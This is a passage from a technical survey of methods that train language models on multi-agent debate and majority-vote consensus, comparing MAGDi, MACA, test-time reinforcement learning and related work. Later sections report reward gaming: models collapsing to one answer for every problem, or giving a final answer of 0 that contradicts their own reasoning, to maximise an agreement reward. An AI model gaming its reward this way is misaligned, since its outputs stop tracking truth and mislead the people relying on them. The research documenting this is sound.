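MAGDi, the system from Chen and colleagues, stores each discussion as a graph to record who replied to whom, which a list of separate traces leaves out. Every response is a node, and an arrow runs from each response to every response in the next round, because each agent read all the previous ones. With three agents, one round of discussion produces six nodes and nine arrows. If the agents agree at once, there is no discussion, and the graph has three nodes and no arrows. This was the most common type of graph in the training data.

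With each node marked right or wrong, the student trains on three tasks together. Besides imitating the correct responses, it learns to score correct reasoning above incorrect reasoning, with this loss for each pair:

loss = max(0, 1 − score of correct response + score of incorrect response)

Scores run from −1 to 1. If the correct response scores 0.6 and the incorrect one 0.2, the loss is 0.6. The loss reaches zero only when the correct response scores at least 1 higher than the incorrect one. In the third task, a small additional network reads the graph and predicts which nodes are correct. The developers remove this network after training, and the student answers new questions from the text alone.

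MAGDi's students scored up to 10 points higher than before training and up to 4 points higher than students of the best single teacher. Aluru and colleagues later ran MAGDi for comparison with their own SMAGDi and found that it beat ordinary fine-tuning by only 0.4 points on one benchmark and 1.6 on another. The benefit of the graph therefore looks uncertain, although teams that re-run a rival's method may not get the best results from it.

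SMAGDi also trains on marked graphs, but its five agents have different roles: lawyer, scientist, mathematician, ethicist and historian. The student is two small models, one that breaks a question into parts and one that answers the parts. It scored 74.6% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps, compared with 84.2% for the group and 68.3% for MAGDi. The competing methods used only one model, the same size as each of SMAGDi's two, so some of SMAGDi's advantage may come from the extra parameters.

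SMAGDi also uses its answer key to decide how much influence each agent has. Before the discussions begin, the developers test the agents on training questions and give the more accurate ones more weight. The ethicist's weight therefore depends on how often it answers benchmark questions correctly. For a moral question like the nurse's, which has no answer key, there would be no such score for setting that weight.

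### A student among stronger teachers

In *Debate, Reflect, and Distill*, the student took part in the discussion, whereas in the systems described so far it only learns from the discussion afterwards. The student was Mistral-7B, a much weaker model than its teachers, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. After each round, a program compared every answer with the answer key. Agents with a wrong answer had to reflect on their mistakes, and agents with the right answer wrote feedback for them. All of this went into the prompt for the next round.

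The student first learns to imitate the correct responses from the discussions through supervised fine-tuning. It then does preference training on pairs of correct and incorrect responses to the same prompt. The prompt includes the reflections and feedback from the previous round. The student's average score on three science subjects and MATH rose from 24.0% to 36.0% after supervised training and to 38.2% after preference training.

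A student trained to imitate only Claude 3.5 reached 35.2%, so using three teachers and a discussion added less than one percentage point at the supervised stage. MAGDi, re-run with data from the same discussions, reached 27.2%.

The reflections and feedback themselves seem to have helped. The trained student's score on physics questions rose from 34.8% to 36.9% after it reviewed its own answers. A student trained without the reflections and feedback scored 31.4% after the same review.

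The answer key determines which models correct the others in this system. A developer without a key could use the majority's answer instead. D and E would then have to explain, with help from A, B and C, why their answer of telling the dying man's family was wrong.

### Two systems that train without a key

In *Debate, Train, Evolve*, Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) tried to make the discussion itself more reliable instead of checking its result. Their prompt tells each agent to look for errors in its own reasoning, criticize two other responses and then revise. An agent that changes its answer must add at least one step of reasoning that is new to the discussion, so counting how many agents agree would not be enough. On GSM-Plus, a hard set of word problems, the prompt cut the rate at which agents gave in to others from 28% to 13%.

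Each entry in the dataset contains the question, the consensus answer and a merged rationale. The rationale includes steps that several agents used and steps that manipulate symbols in a new way. This rule makes sense for algebra, but on the nurse's question it would probably drop D's suggestion that she urge the patient to contact his son, because only D made it and it involves no symbols.

Training uses a consensus reward, which depends on three properties of the student's response:

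reward = 2 × (1 if the answer matches the consensus, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × format score + 0.5 × e^(−length/120)

With a perfect format score of 1 and a length of 120 tokens, a response gets a reward of about 2.68 if it matches the consensus and 0.68 if it does not. The reward doesn't depend on the merged rationale, so giving the group's reasons doesn't increase it.

After one round of training, six models gained an average of 8.9 points on GSM-Plus. They also beat a three-agent discussion among untrained copies by 2.4 points, whereas single models trained with the simplest recipe usually lost to such a group. The gains depended largely on the training method. The consensus reward improved all three models in one comparison, but supervised fine-tuning on the discussion answers improved only the smallest, from 42.0% to 47.3%. The other two fell from 61.8% to 58.3% and from 68.6% to 67.9%.

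Srivastava and colleagues also found that training on every question worked better, by 4.4 points on average, than training only on those where the agents had at first disagreed. Questions that the agents agree on immediately are evidently still useful training data in mathematics. The researchers did not test open-ended tasks, which they list as a limitation.

In a newer approach, the student learns from probabilities instead of finished responses. In *MAD-OPD* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the student writes a response while two larger teacher models discuss the same question. With the transcript of the discussion in its prompt, each teacher then goes through the student's response token by token and computes the probability of every possible next token. The student trains to bring its own probabilities closer to the teachers' without seeing the transcript, so it learns to write as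 if it had read the discussion.

Teachers that state higher confidence after the discussion are weighted more heavily, though the effect is mild. Even if one teacher stated a confidence of 100 and the other 0, their weights would be 73% and 27%.

A student model with 4 billion parameters, taught by models with 14 and 8 billion, improved its average on five tests of coding and tool use from 27.8% to 34.7%. It reached 31.7% when it learned from the stronger teacher alone, and 31.3% when it learned from both without discussion. This is fairly good evidence that the discussion helped, since adding a second teacher without it did not. The loss does not use an answer key, but the researchers used benchmark scores to choose which saved version of the student to keep. A developer working on moral questions could not choose a version in the same way.

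### Which methods need an answer key

The table covers only uses of the key to prepare data or training signals. All of these studies also tested the trained models with known answers or other automatic checks.

| System | What the student learns from | What the answer key does |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest recipe (Subramaniam and colleagues) | Responses that match the consensus label | Nothing |
| AgentArk (Luo and colleagues) | Correct and corrective traces, in some versions with scored steps | Removes agents whose final answer is wrong |
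| MAGDi (Chen and colleagues) | Graphs of all responses | Marks every response as right or wrong |
| SMAGDi (Aluru and colleagues) | Graphs of all responses, plus questions broken into parts | Marks every response and sets each agent's influence |
| *Debate, Reflect, and Distill* | Correct responses, then pairs of correct and incorrect ones with feedback | Decides who reflects, who gives feedback and which response to prefer |
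| Debate, Train, Evolve (Srivastava and colleagues) | A reward for matching the consensus answer | Nothing |
| MAD-OPD (Wang and colleagues) | Token probabilities from teachers that have read the transcript | Nothing |

AgentArk cannot be applied unchanged to moral questions, because its filter requires a known answer. The obvious substitute is the consensus label, but the filter would then keep every majority response and remove every minority one, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. AgentArk also has a step that looks for different lines of reasoning leading to the correct answer. On the nurse's question, that step would treat "keep it" as correct, so the student might see three arguments for keeping the secret and none for telling the family.

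## Training on the contrast between majority and minority reasoning

Samanta and colleagues also train on the minority's reasoning, which a filter that keeps only majority responses would discard. Their method, Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA), trains a model without an answer key to favor the majority's reasoning over the minority's.

### How the vote sorts the responses

After three copies of a model discuss a question, a program sorts their final responses into two sets. The majority set, G⁺, contains the responses that match the consensus label, and the minority set, G⁻, contains the rest.

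In one of the paper's examples, a driver named Sophia used 4 gallons of gas to travel 100 miles and wants to know how far she can go on a full tank of 12 gallons. Her car does 25 miles per gallon, so the answer is 300 miles. One untrained agent worked this out, but the other two answered 48, which became the group's answer. If this were a training question, G⁺ would contain the two wrong responses and G⁻ the only correct one.

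If all three agents give different answers, the program picks one of them at random as the label. With untrained copies of the smallest model, Qwen-2B, this happened in nearly half of the final votes on grade-school word problems.

The vote was still informative overall. In a sample of 742 questions, 68% of majority responses were correct, compared with 28% of minority responses. The researchers also tried sorting responses by the probability the model assigned them, but this separated right from wrong much less well (52% correct against 33%). However, more than a quarter of the responses that the vote would train the model to avoid were correct.

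### Four ways to train on the two sets

MACA has four versions, which use the same notation. The prompt is x, and the response is y, written y⁺ if it comes from G⁺ and y⁻ if it comes from G⁻. The model being trained assigns the whole response a probability of π(y | x), and a reference model, which is a frozen copy from before the training, assigns it π_ref(y | x).

The first version is plain imitation of the majority:

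loss = −average of log π(y⁺ | x)

It ignores G⁻ and is essentially the simplest recipe of Subramaniam and colleagues.

The second is a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes several new responses to each question during training, eight in this case. Each gets a reward r(y) of 1 if its answer matches the stored consensus label and 0 if it does not. What counts is how a response compares with the others in its batch:

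A(y) = r(y) − r̄

loss = −average of [A(y) × log π(y | x)] + λ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r̄ is the average reward of the eight responses, and A(y) is the "advantage" of one of them. The last term penalizes moving away from the reference model. KL measures the distance between the two models' probabilities, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If six of the eight responses match the label, r̄ is 0.75, so each match has an advantage of 0.25 and each of the other two responses has −0.75. If seven match, each match has 0.125 and the other response has −0.875, which is seven times as large in size. If all eight match, every advantage is zero. The usual version of GRPO, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives it, also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards.

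The third version is direct preference optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it for data in which a person has chosen the better of two responses. MACA puts the vote in the person's place. The formula is easier to read with a shorthand for the log-ratio, which shows how much more or less probable a response has become since training began:

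R(y) = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

loss = −log σ(β × [R(y⁺) − R(y⁻)])

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how far the model may drift from the reference model, and higher values keep it closer. MACA sets β to 0.1.

DPO pairs every majority response with every minority response. In Sophia's case the agents split 2 to 1, so there are two pairs, each made up of one of the wrong responses and the same correct one. Before training, all log-ratios are 0 and the loss for each pair is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose that after some training the majority responses have a log-ratio of 2, meaning that they are about 7.4 times as probable as before, and the minority response has −1, meaning that it is about 0.37 times as probable. Then

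loss = −log σ(0.1 × [2 − (−1)]) = −log σ(0.3) ≈ −log 0.574 ≈ 0.55

The loss has gone down, which counts as an improvement by this measure, but the model is now more likely to answer 48. The correct response also appears in both pairs, so training pushes its probability down twice and the probability of each wrong response up once.

A log-ratio of 2 can come from tiny changes in token probabilities. In a response of 200 tokens, each token only needs to become about 1% more probable. DPO affects the reasoning as well as the final answer because every token of both responses enters the loss.

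The fourth version, Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), does without pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on a psychological theory of how people weigh gains and losses. It needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each response:

loss = −λ₊ × average of log σ(β × R(y⁺)) − λ₋ × average of log σ(−β × R(y⁻))

The weights λ₊ and λ₋ keep the larger set from dominating the loss. With both weights set to 1 and the same log-ratios as above, the loss is about 0.60 + 0.64 = 1.24, down from 1.39 before training. The original method also compares each log-ratio with a reference point, which MACA's formula leaves out.

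### Only divided votes produce pairs

If all the agents agree, G⁻ is empty. DPO then has no pair to train on and learns nothing from the question. With k agents in the majority out of M, the number of pairs is k × (M − k):

| Vote among five agents | Pairs for DPO |
|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 4 |
| 3–2 | 6 |

About 70% of the 742 sampled questions gave a usable contrast. The other three versions can also use unanimous questions. Imitation and KTO treat all responses to them as good examples, and GRPO learns whenever a new response differs from the label.

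For mathematics, skipping unanimous questions seems harmless. The model needs little practice on questions that all the agents get right, and training on a wrong answer they all share would reinforce the mistake.

The effect could be quite different on moral questions, though this is an inference from the formula, because Samanta and colleagues trained only on mathematics. Agents would presumably agree at once that torturing animals for fun is wrong, so that question would yield no pairs. The training data would consist entirely of questions that still divided the agents at the end, and the model would learn to favor the larger side on each. If every pair counts equally, a 3–2 split has more influence than a 4–1 split, so the most evenly divided questions would shape the model most.

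In the discussion about the nurse, the pairs DPO trains on depend on when the agents stop. After round 2, the vote was 4–1 for keeping the secret. DPO would get four pairs, and in all four the rejected response would be E's argument that the family will find out anyway and feel betrayed. After round 3, the vote was unanimous, so DPO would skip the question.

### What the trained models gained

The researchers trained four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each discussion had three agents and two rounds. To reduce computation, the researchers limited each response to 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, and used a compressed format for the models' parameters. For each of three mathematics benchmarks, they used 1,500 questions for training and 500 others for testing. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, MATH of competition problems and MathQA of multiple-choice questions. The table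 gives the percentage of correct answers when one model answers alone, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Test | Untrained | Imitation | GRPO | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B | MATH | 7.7 | 11.5 | 18.1 | 20.2 | 23.5 |
| Qwen-2B | GSM8K | 23.0 | 24.8 | 34.4 | 45.1 | 43.9 |
| Qwen-2B | MathQA | 5.0 | 5.3 | 17.3 | 22.2 | 20.9 |
| Llama-3B | MATH | 27.9 | 25.9 | 35.2 | 40.6 | 40.7 |
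| Llama-3B | GSM8K | 57.3 | 56.0 | 52.4 | 65.8 | 65.0 |
| Llama-3B | MathQA | 23.9 | 23.4 | 30.1 | 42.8 | 45.0 |
| Phi-4B | MATH | 34.6 | 34.6 | 37.4 | 33.8 | 34.6 |
| Phi-4B | GSM8K | 67.3 | 69.6 | 67.1 | 75.6 | 76.9 |
| Phi-4B | MathQA | 34.9 | 34.0 | 45.5 | 33.9 | 33.9 |
| Llama-8B | MATH | 22.9 | 23.2 | 29.7 | 39.4 | 46.0 |
| Llama-8B | GSM8K | 57.9 | 42.1 | 62.5 | 72.4 | 77.4 |
| Llama-8B | MathQA | 29.7 | 30.8 | 33.1 | 38.4 | 51.2 |
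| Average | | 32.7 | 31.8 | 38.6 | 44.2 | 46.6 |

DPO doubled Llama-8B's score on MATH, from 22.9% to 46.0%, while imitation left it almost unchanged at 23.2%. On GSM8K, imitation lowered the same model's score from 57.9% to 42.1%. Averaged over all twelve tests, imitation lowered scores slightly and DPO raised them by 14 points. Phi-4B was the exception, since neither DPO nor KTO helped it on MATH or MathQA, where GRPO did best.

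Imitation worked better for Subramaniam and colleagues, raising eleven of their twelve scores. Its failure here may therefore be related to the setup, such as the short responses. Still, the contrastive methods have a large advantage, which makes sense because two responses to the same question usually have a lot in common. Imitation reinforces all of the majority response, including whatever it shares with the minority response, while DPO's loss depends on the difference between them.

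A single model trained with DPO beat the untrained group in five of the twelve tests, including all three with Llama-8B. With the simplest recipe, the single model did so in only one. For a developer who wants a single model, this comparison is more useful than one of the paper's headline figures, a gain of almost 27 points on MATH, because that gain is for a group of trained Llama-8B models that still hold a discussion.

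The training prompts also include the other agents' first-round responses, so the model practices responding to a discussion that it will not have when it works alone. Leaving these responses out made hardly any difference to the single model. Over eight tests, DPO averaged 51.5% with them and 51.9% without them. Including the responses mainly helped models that later took part in discussions.

### Training on a vote without discussion

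Two earlier methods train on a vote among independent answers. The first, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), trains a model on the test questions without their answers. The model answers each question 64 times, the most common answer becomes the label, and GRPO rewards the responses that match it. One 7-billion-parameter model improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 competition problems and from 46.7% to 83.4% on 500 problems selected from MATH. The MATH result was close to the model's score after training on the true answers.

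This is surprising, because the labels were often wrong. On AIME, only 37% of them were right at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were right. Zuo and colleagues call the explanation a "lucky hit". Suppose that, of ten responses to the question about the gems, three say 560, two give the correct 595, and five each give a different wrong number. The label is 560, so the three responses that say 560 get a reward and the two correct ones don't. The other five rightly get nothing, so half of the rewards are right even though the label is wrong.

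The explanation depends on wrong answers being scattered. On AIME, the most common answer made up only about 17% of the untrained model's responses. The nurse's question has only two possible answers. If one of them is right and the label is wrong, every reward will be wrong too, because each response either matches the wrong label or gives the right answer. A fixed list of verdicts makes moral answers easy to count, but it also removes most of the protection that TTRL has in mathematics.

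Later work is more cautious about this reward, even in mathematics. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers it reliable only while the correct answer holds a majority. Once the correct answer loses that majority, training can eliminate it. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that majority voting discards all minority responses regardless of quality, and that a majority may reflect a systematic bias.

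The second method is ScPO, from Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*. The model answers each question eight times, and a response with the most common answer is paired with one that has the least common answer. The loss is similar to DPO's, with an added imitation term, but each pair has a weight:

w = (votes for the preferred answer − votes for the rejected answer) / number of responses

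ScPO gives a 7–1 vote a weight of 0.75, a 5–3 vote 0.25, and a tie 0. In the first round of training on mathematics, it also drops questions on which the top answer has less than half the votes. Close votes therefore count for less in ScPO, whereas MACA gives them full weight. On moral questions, ScPO's rule would train the model less strongly on the most contested ones than MACA's would.

ScPO also needs a dissenting response for each pair. Such responses become hard to find as training makes the model more consistent, so Prasad and colleagues generate eight more responses with a setting that makes the output more varied. This allows questions on which the model nearly always agrees with itself to enter the training data.

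Two rounds of ScPO raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 41.2% to 63.9% on GSM8K and from 14.5% to 19.7% on MATH. Training with an answer key gave 64.3% and 20.3%. Imitating the majority's responses gave only 56.7% and 17.0%, so training on the contrast again worked better than imitation. The weights also helped, since the GSM8K score after the first round was 61.0% with them and 58.5% without them.

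Samanta and colleagues compared MACA's DPO version with simplified forms of both methods. The starting scores differ from those in the main results, so only comparisons within this table are meaningful.

| Training | Qwen-2B | Llama-3B | Phi-4B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, untrained | 9.4 | 40.2 | 39.8 | 36.0 |
| MATH, TTRL-style | 27.4 | 45.5 | 45.9 | 43.5 |
| MATH, ScPO-style | 11.7 | 43.6 | 39.9 | 39.7 |
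| MATH, MACA | 26.1 | 52.7 | 46.7 | 53.1 |
| GSM8K, untrained | 26.4 | 72.8 | 76.4 | 67.8 |
| GSM8K, TTRL-style | 50.9 | 50.5 | 81.2 | 54.3 |
| GSM8K, ScPO-style | 42.3 | 74.4 | 82.3 | 80.7 |
| GSM8K, MACA | 50.2 | 76.5 | 83.7 | 86.0 |

MACA gained 13.3 points on average, compared with 5.7 for ScPO-style training and 3.8 for TTRL-style training. The TTRL-style average includes Llama-3B and Llama-8B, which both got much worse on GSM8K.

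This is some of the better evidence that discussion produces useful training data, but the comparison favors MACA. The rival versions were trained on labels from the three agents' first answers, whereas TTRL normally counts 64 votes and ScPO eight. The ScPO-style version also left out ScPO's weights. Three agents discussing for two rounds produce six responses, so a fairer test would at least have used a vote among six independent answers. Choi and colleagues found that plain votes often beat discussion, and a bigger vote might well have closed part of the gap.

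### Consensus labels and true labels

The researchers also repeated the training with correct answers in place of consensus labels. For a model working alone, DPO did slightly better with consensus labels, averaging 51.5% over eight tests compared with 49.1% with correct answers. GRPO did slightly better with correct answers, at 44.5% compared with 42.8%. KTO did much better with consensus labels, but mostly because training on correct answers cut Llama-3B's GSM8K score from 57.3% to 27.3%. That drop looks more like unstable training than a flaw in the correct answers.

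It is too early to conclude that a consensus is as good as the truth. About a third of the majority responses in the researchers' sample were wrong, and labels with that many errors shouldn't match a perfect key if the model were mainly learning which answers are correct. The errors may largely cancel out, as they do in TTRL, or much of what the models learned may be something that both kinds of labels reward, such as finishing the response before the limit.

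### Finishing within the token limit

A response that reaches 256 tokens is cut off, and it counts as wrong if it has no final answer yet. On MATH, 83% of the untrained Qwen-2B's responses reached this limit. Responses that give an answer in time are more likely to be in the majority, so training favors short, complete responses.

The researchers tested some of the trained models again with a limit of 2,048 tokens, which no response reached.

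| Model and test | Limit of 256: before and after training | Gain | Limit of 2,048: before and after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B, MathQA | 29.1, 45.8 | 16.7 | 45.8, 60.8 | 15.0 |
| Qwen-2B, MATH | 11.6, 26.8 | 15.2 | 38.9, 45.2 | 6.3 |
| Qwen-2B, GSM8K | 25.9, 52.7 | 26.8 | 48.9, 71.3 | 22.4 |

Most of the gain remained in two of the three cases, so the models did get better at mathematics. But on MATH, more than half of the gain was lost. Raising the limit for the untrained Qwen-2B increased its score from 11.6% to 38.9%, above the 26.8% it reached through training under the short limit.

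A further test used models trained on all three benchmarks together. With a limit of 256 tokens, this training raised Llama-3B's score by 21.2 points on MATH and 10.8 on GSM8K. With 512 tokens, it raised the MATH score by 6.4 points and lowered the GSM8K score by 0.2. Qwen-2B kept nearly all of its gains, and its gain on MATH grew.

Samanta and colleagues estimate that 69–100% of the improvement came from better reasoning and the rest from completing more responses. They attribute none of Qwen-2B's gain on MATH to completion, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that doubling the limit raised the untrained model's score from 10.4% to 32.8%. The true share due to better reasoning probably varies a lot between models and tests, and for Llama-3B on GSM8K it may be close to zero.

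The same caution applies to results outside mathematics. The paper reports that Qwen-2B's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose 16.3 points, from 0.4% to 16.7%. That is still below the 25% expected from random guessing, since each question has four options. On commonsense questions, the same model rose from 3.8% to 63.4%, but 38 of those 60 points came from putting the answer in the required format, for instance in a box instead of after the words "The answer is".

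This kind of gain has no counterpart in moral questions. A response about the nurse that reaches a verdict within 200 words is easier to count than one that runs out of space, but it may be worse advice. Even without the limit, the trained models' responses were 22–36% shorter than those of the untrained models. Shorter responses are more efficient in arithmetic, but in a dilemma they might leave out the case for the other side.

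### Limits that the researchers acknowledge

Samanta and colleagues list three limitations. The first is that the model must already be fairly competent. Qwen-2B solved none of the problems from a harder competition within 256 tokens, and training on the other benchmarks did not change this.

MACA also doesn't check the steps of the reasoning, so a response like agent E's last one, which only followed the others, can still count as a good example.

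The third limitation is that the method could amplify the model's existing biases. The training curves suggest how this could happen, because under DPO the majority responses became only slightly more probable or stayed about the same, while the minority responses became much less probable. The researchers conclude that the training "primarily discourages generation of minority or outlier outputs". If most of the agents share a bias, responses without it will usually be in the minority, so the training suppresses them. None of the experiments measured whether this happens. The researchers leave better use of the minority's reasoning to future work.

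## Repeated training on a model's own agreement

Once a developer has trained a model on a group's consensus, they can have copies of that model hold the next round of discussions and train the next model on what the copies agree on. After the first round, the labels come from a model that has already learned to give the earlier labels, rather than from the original model, so agreement may rise simply because of the previous round's training.

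The loop can also operate inside a single training run. In test-time reinforcement learning, the labels for each batch of questions come from the model as updated on the previous batch. MACA avoids this within a run because it stores its labels before training begins, but the loop would return if a developer repeated the whole procedure.

### How a small majority becomes near-certainty

Most reinforcement learning for language models, including GRPO, balances the reward against a KL penalty. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the goal as maximizing the average reward minus β times KL, where β is a constant. A short calculation shows how this affects the model's answers to the nurse's question.

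Suppose the model answers "keep it" with probability q before a round of training and p afterwards. "Keep it" is the majority answer, so it earns a reward of 1, and "tell them" earns 0. The average reward is then p, and training tries to maximize

p − β × [p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

The bracket is the KL distance for two answers. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to p is zero, which gives

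log(p/(1 − p)) = log(q/(1 − q)) + 1/β

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). For any number of answers, the rule is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

where ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled so that they add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the same rule.

With β = 0.5, the majority answer's odds grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4, each round. The table shows the majority answer's probability in percent for three starting points.

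| Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 88.5 | 98.3 |
| 60 | 91.7 | 98.8 |
| 80 | 96.7 | 99.5 |

A 60/40 split therefore becomes about 92/8 after one round and 99/1 after two. By then, the near tie and the clear majority are almost equally lopsided, so the model's answers barely show which question was the most contested.

The formula increases the share of the majority answer whether or not that answer is right. The developer wants correct answers to a sum to rise from 60% to 99%, but the same process makes a mistake nearly certain if it starts out in 60% of the model's answers.

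Real training differs from this calculation in several ways. By the arithmetic of Condorcet's theorem, five independent agents that each have a 60% chance of choosing "keep it" will still pick "tell them" in about a third of votes. When that happens, the same formula lowers the chance of "keep it" from 60% to 17%, and the next vote will probably favor "tell them" again. The model still becomes nearly certain, but of an answer determined partly by chance.

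The calculation also penalizes each round's change from the latest model. If the penalty is always measured from the original model instead, a second round gives 92% again and the drift stops there. Real training runs often end before reaching the best balance between reward and penalty, which also slows the drift. The formula treats every question separately, although the model uses the same parameters to answer them all.

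This last simplification leaves out a cruder way to earn the reward. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model could exploit a majority vote by answering "0" to every mathematics problem, because all its responses would agree and earn the full reward.

### Variety over five rounds

Subramaniam and colleagues ran the loop for five rounds on competition mathematics, using the same 500 training questions each time. When they fine-tuned a single model, its accuracy peaked after the first round and then fell. They suspect the model had become fixed on a small range of responses.

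They checked this by measuring variety in several ways. One measure was the share of agents whose final answer differed from the majority's. For another, they used a separate language model to convert each response into a list of numbers, then compared the lists to see how much the reasoning differed. Variety dropped considerably for the repeatedly trained single model.

It held up much better in their full system, which trains each agent, including the critics, separately on its own responses. With Phi-3, the group's accuracy rose from 58.8% after the first round to 66.0% after the fifth, and with Mistral it rose from 22.5% to 28.2%. Ways of adding variety that take less compute did less well. Making a single model's choice of words more random did not produce the same gains. Giving each untrained copy of Llama 3 its own name and role in the prompt also fell short, scoring 50.8% on MATH,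 compared with 57.4% for one round of separate training.

The paper offers a simple model of why separate training helps. Each agent has a skill score for three topics, and the scores always add up to 1. An agent trains on the questions it answers correctly, so it gets the most practice in its best topic:

new skill ∝ old skill × (1 + old skill)

An agent with topic scores of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 moves to about 0.42, 0.29 and 0.29, and the gap between the first topic and the others keeps growing. Another agent may start with a small lead in a different topic, so the group as a whole stays varied.

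In this model, every agent narrows, much as in the drift formula, and the group benefits only because the agents narrow in different directions. That doesn't help a developer who wants one model to answer alone. Subramaniam and colleagues suggest distilling the finished group into a single model, but they did not test this.

The agents may also differ less than they seem to, because they all train toward the same consensus label. On the nurse's question, they might learn different arguments for keeping the secret but all learn to keep it.

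### One answer to every question

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues ran the loop continuously and for much longer in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). At each step, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in mathematics wrote 32 responses to each of 16 problems, and the program rewarded those that matched the majority. The researchers trained the model on three sets of problems and tested it on other competitions.

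At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. On two of the three sets, it roughly matched a model trained with an answer key. On the third, DAPO, which has 17,398 hard competition problems, its accuracy peaked after 400–600 steps at about 75% of what training with a key eventually reached. Its accuracy then collapsed just as the agreement reward rose sharply. By step 1,200, it was answering every problem with incoherent text followed by the number 1.

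The penalty for change did little to prevent this. The researchers set its weight, β, to 0.001, a common choice. With a β that small, the formula allows the odds to grow by a factor of e^1000. In practice, only the limited number of training steps kept the model from changing more.

Shafayat and colleagues argue that collapsing maximizes the reward, because a model that always gives the same answer is perfectly consistent. On hard problems, giving the same answer every time may also be easier to learn than mathematics. This would explain why the collapse came sooner on DAPO than on MATH, where it appeared only after more than two passes through the data.

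When the researchers trained the model on just 30 competition problems, they saw the milder outcome, near-certainty on each question separately. The model settled on a single answer to almost every problem, but its accuracy stayed high. They think training had nothing left to change once all the responses to a problem agreed, whereas a large dataset keeps supplying problems on which the model's responses still differ.

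They found three ways to avoid the collapse:

- **Stopping early.** A small set of problems with known answers shows when accuracy peaks.
- **Freezing the labels.** The original model votes once on every question, and those votes remain the labels throughout. Training was more stable, and the results were about as good.
- **Using easier problems.** Training on the easiest third of DAPO produced no collapse in three passes. The researchers could select these problems by the size of the majority, without an answer key.

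Only the first of these strictly needs an answer key. But on moral questions, keeping only the questions with large majorities would remove the dilemmas. Freezing the labels would stop later rounds from reinforcing one another, but the model would still train toward whichever answer won the first vote.

Zhang and colleagues change the reward instead. They noticed that the intermediate steps in correct solutions tend to point to the final answer early and keep pointing to it, while those in wrong solutions tend to shift between answers. Their method, CoVo, rewards this consistency and adds a bonus for exploring less probable steps. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with CoVo solved 51.2% of the MATH test problems, almost the same as the 51.8% it solved when trained with GRPO and an answer key.

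The idea is clever, but reasoning that heads for one conclusion from the start is a doubtful ideal for a dilemma. A response that took the family's side seriously before deciding to keep the secret would count as wavering by this measure, and would probably score lower than one that argued for secrecy from the first line.

The model's earlier training also matters. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that majority rewards reliably helped only models that already had extra training in mathematics. A general 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on science questions, then collapsed after about 500 steps.

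In two responses from step 846, one about a sugar solution and the other about a moment of inertia, the model reached the correct answer in its reasoning and then gave 0 as its final answer. The other responses to each question also ended in 0, so the reward was perfect. A vote that counts only final answers couldn't detect that the answer didn't match the reasoning.

Varied responses were not enough for a model to learn well. In a related test with only eight training questions and correct labels, a Llama model's responses stayed more varied than those of the Qwen models, but it improved less on new problems. Its mathematical reasoning often did not support its answers, even when they were correct. Rahman and colleagues got a Llama model to benefit from majority rewards by first training it on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and 43,500 worked solutions. They had kept only solutions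 with correct final answers, so this remedy also depends on an answer key.

Agreement can rise faster than accuracy even without a dramatic collapse. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the AIME 2024 problems with majority labels. The majority's share of the responses rose much faster than it did in training with correct labels. Once that share approached its limit, around step 125, accuracy leveled off as well.

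The final scores were 22.1% with majority labels and 62.7% with correct ones. The gap overstates how much accuracy is lost by using majority labels, because the second model trained on the answers to the test problems. Still, Yang and colleagues view the "lucky hit" less favorably than Zuo and colleagues do. They think the pull toward consistent answers is a major reason the model stops improving so early.

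### Why wrong labels often do little harm

Test-time reinforcement learning has made a model's single answers more accurate than its original vote. Before training, the most common of 64 answers was right on 66.4% of the MATH test problems. After training, the model's single answers were right more often than that, and its vote was right on 85.2%. If each question had followed the drift formula separately, training could at best have made single answers about as accurate as the original vote.

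Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at the whole batch of questions. For each question, training computes a gradient, the direction in which to shift the parameters so that rewarded responses become more probable. It then adds up the gradients from the whole batch and shifts the parameters once. With 64 or more questions in a batch, a question's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own question, and the harm from wrong labels depends mainly on whether many of them push the parameters in the same direction.

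The length of a sum of gradients shows why:

length of the sum = s × √(B × [1 + (B − 1) × ρ])

B is the number of gradients, s is their typical length and ρ is their average alignment, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The sum of 256 unrelated gradients is only 16 times as long as a single gradient, because they mostly cancel out. With an average alignment of 0.022, the sum is 41 times as long.

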